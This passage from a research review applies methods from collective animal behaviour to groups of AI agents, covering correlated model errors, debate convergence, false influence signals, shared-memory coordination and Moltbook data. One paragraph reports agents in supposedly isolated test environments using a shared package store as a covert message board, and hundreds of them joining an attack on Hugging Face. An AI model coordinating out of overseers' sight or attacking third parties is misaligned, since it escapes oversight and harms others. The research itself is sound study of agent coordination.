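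Shared weights also weaken the many-wrongs effect, because copies of a model make many of the same mistakes. Using different models only partly helps, because they share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. With three wrong options, the models would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so substantially more often, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so improving the members of a group can make it less diverse.

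*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated errors, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and three with a correlation of 0.2 to about 2.1. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that judged the same items had a lower average correlation, 0.39, but were still equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

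A group's majority vote can even be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some such agreement may come from the test rather than the models, because when the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer is marked as making the same mistake.

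Communication removes much of the independence that remains. Batra and colleagues followed debates for 12 rounds on questions where the three agents had initially disagreed. By the end, the agents were together equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reflected alone. A value near 1 means that the agents are nearly always right or wrong together. They may still be right most of the time, but their agreement after a debate gives a user little more evidence than one agent's answer.

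### Turning text into states and distances

An animal's heading is already a number, but a researcher has to decide how to turn an agent's message into data. The simplest method is to keep only the option the agent chose. That suits a vote, but it discards the reasoning, which had more influence than the bare answer in the Qwen debates. If the researcher keeps the full text, messages repeat too rarely to count how often each one occurs. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word messages.

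*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) instead uses a language model to estimate how probable a text is. Its "semantic transfer entropy" measures how much one user's earlier posts help predict another user's next post, after accounting for the rest of the recorded discussion. This avoids sorting posts into categories, but a news feed that both users read could still produce a false link between them.

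Measuring correlation length requires distances between agents as well as their states, and text doesn't provide distances or neighbours. De Nobili supplied both by arranging agents on a grid. In a network, the natural distance is the number of links between two agents, but this can grow so slowly with group size that it leaves little room for the finite-size scaling that physicists used on midges. In a random network where each agent has ten links, two agents are typically about three links apart if there are 1,000 agents and about six if there are a million, whereas a flock that grew a thousandfold at constant density would become ten times as long.

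The order in which a prompt lists the neighbours may also matter. De Nobili notes that an agent reads the list as a sequence of words and may respond to its arrangement as well as to how many neighbours say "yes". A rule fitted only to the count would miss any effect of arrangement. Shuffling the list for every query, as Wang did, prevents any one neighbour from having a permanent advantage.

### Turn order, schedules and drift

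The 0.12-second delay at which transfer entropy peaked in tetras may reflect how quickly a fish reacts, but delays between AI agents often depend on when the software lets each one act. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares two common arrangements. In a synchronous debate, all the agents answer at once and then read each other's answers before the next round. In a round-robin debate, they answer one after another.

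In a round-robin debate, later speakers have read the first speaker's answer, so methods based on time lags tend to identify the first speaker as a leader. That speaker may really influence the others. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, reports that early contributions can anchor later reasoning and increase conformity. But the influence may come from the position rather than the agent, as with shiners at the edge of a school. Researchers can check by changing the speaking order and seeing whether the same agent still leads. Synchronous rounds remove the advantage of speaking first, but they make every response arrive exactly one round later, so lags no longer show who reacts fastest.

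Timers can make one agent appear to lead another when neither influences the other. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes coding agents that a timer starts at most once an hour. If one agent starts on the hour and another starts ten minutes later, and both respond to the same new software fault, the second will seem to follow the first every time.

Gradual changes in behavior can also create false links. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured transfer entropy between pairs of simple learning programs from separate runs of a game, so neither could influence the other. The programs, which were not language models, began by trying actions at random and did so less often as they learned. The usual test, which compares the result with shuffled records, still showed significant influence in 100%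 of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another.

The test fails because both records drift during training. One program's behaviour indicates roughly how far training has gone, which helps predict the behaviour of any other program at the same stage. Shuffling a whole record destroys the drift, so the real records look related by comparison. Papadopoulos and Psannis instead shuffled only within short blocks of training time, which preserves the drift. False positives fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the 5% that the test allows, but the rate was still 9.8% in a version of one game with four learners. Animal records can also drift, for example as fish get used to a frightening substance, so shuffling within short blocks is useful there too.

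### Influence outside the messages

Ants influence each other by touch and by leaving pheromone trails. The trails are an example of what biologists call stigmergy, which is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that agents can coordinate this way through shared documents, code repositories and task queues. An analysis of only the agents' messages will miss this coordination.

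Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether agents would use such a channel without knowing that it was shared. In each group of four, two agents held halves of one problem. One had to add the digits of 861298, which sum to 34, and the other had to add the digits of 659838, which sum to 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each agent could save notes in a store that the prompt described as part of its own workspace. No prompt mentioned other agents, and the agents could not send messages.

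Both GPT-6 Astra agents found the answer in 49 of 50 groups in the original experiment, and in 47 of 50 in a version that a second researcher built from a written description. When the researchers gave each agent a private store but kept the same prompts and tools, the number fell to 0 in both versions. This change removes a channel instead of an animal, and it alters nothing else that the agents can see at the start.

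The agents may not have been trying to communicate. They saved their half of the problem in all 50 groups even when nobody else could read it, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves. An agent that reads another's note also isn't necessarily influenced by it. In one group, two agents with unrelated problems saved results under the same name. One read the other's number, 77, recognized that it was wrong for its own problem, and submitted its own answer of 52.

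Whether GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's notes depended on an ordinary instruction. When told to "check your workspace again before submitting", they read another agent's note in all 50 groups. Without that instruction they did so in 1 of 50, because they looked at the workspace only once, while it was still empty. With the instruction, the result was the same when all four agents had to finish each step before any could begin the next, so timing was not the main explanation.

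Such channels also matter outside the laboratory. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents in supposedly separate OpenAI test environments used a shared store of software packages as a message board. The evaluation organization METR counted about 1,200 agents on it, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A coordinating program can also influence several agents at once. In *Instant Software Factories*, a manager program assigns tasks through a shared board and adjusts the agents' models and schedules. Two agents that change course together may both be following the manager. Causation entropy can account for this if the record includes the manager's instructions and every entry on the board, each labeled with its author.

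### Changing models and familiar experiments

A starling species changes little between two winters, but a company can replace or alter an AI model at any time. The route a request takes to a model can also affect the reply. Abrahamsson and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to GPT-5.4 mini directly through OpenAI and through an intermediary service. The direct replies always contained one action, as instructed, but 7 of the 50 replies through the intermediary contained several, and the software rejected them.

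In the main experiment, the rejected replies often came from agents about to save a note, so the remaining groups contained fewer agents that shared information. Agents read another agent's note in 33 of 50 groups in one version and 6 of 29 in the other. Video tracking has a similar weakness, because it fails most often when animals crowd together.

An agent's behaviour can also change as its record of past events grows. In the experiment by Hishiki and colleagues, agents cooperated 90% of the time with no memory of earlier games, 26% with a memory of one encounter per opponent, and 8% with a memory of three. Cooperation largely persisted when the researchers left out the agents' personality descriptions, so the effect depends on the prompt. A response function measured in agents without memory, such as Baumann and Starnini's, may therefore stop applying once agents accumulate a history.

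Unlike animals, language models have been trained on descriptions of many famous experiments on groups. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people often repeated a wrong answer that others had given first. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that a model in the same situation may recognize the experiment and act out the known result. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar criticism of the best-known studies of agent societies, whose results would look the same if the models were reproducing experiments from their training data. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar task, or alter a familiar one so that the published result would be wrong.

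Prompts can also tell agents to produce the behaviour a study is meant to test for. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) cites a study whose prompts told agents to demonstrate confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Finding that bias in the group then shows mainly that the agents follow instructions.

When a pattern is widespread in a species, biologists have some reason to ask what advantage it gave, though Hein and colleagues had to simulate evolution to show that emergent sensing could arise that way. No comparable history links a pattern among agents to a benefit for the group. Developers do choose between models and prompts, but not necessarily for how well groups of agents perform. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring the benefit directly:

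Γ = group's performance / best performance of one agent with the same resources

If a team solves 80% of its problems and a single agent with the same computing budget solves 84%, Γ is 0.95, and the team isn't worth using, however well it coordinates. The budgets must be equal because a group often does better simply by using more computation. Batra and colleagues likewise compared debate with solitary reflection over the same number of rounds. Debate was clearly more accurate only for Llama, whose accuracy fell when its agents reflected alone.

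### Field data from Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the closest thing to a field site for studying them. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) analysed its first three and a half days. A few accounts produced much of the activity, and pairs of accounts were on average only 2.9 links apart. Human social networks also have these features, but general properties of networks can produce them, so they are weak evidence that agents socialize as people do.

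It is also unclear whose behaviour the posts represent. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), the people who run the agents write files that set what an agent believes, how it writes and which topics it discusses. Some people also got past the site's checks and posted spam. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used how regularly agents posted to try to separate autonomous agents from those influenced by people. It traced the site's widely discussed posts about AI consciousness to accounts with clear signs of human involvement. Regular timing is an imperfect sign of autonomy, though, because a person can rewrite an agent's instructions without changing when it posts.

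Instructions from the platform affect many agents at once. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that new hard limits changed agents' behaviour overnight, including how much they posted and commented, while milder guidance had little effect. Two agents that never read each other's posts would change at the same time under such a limit, so a test that shuffled their whole records could wrongly detect influence between them. Researchers who know when the instructions changed can shuffle only within the periods between changes, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did with blocks of training time.
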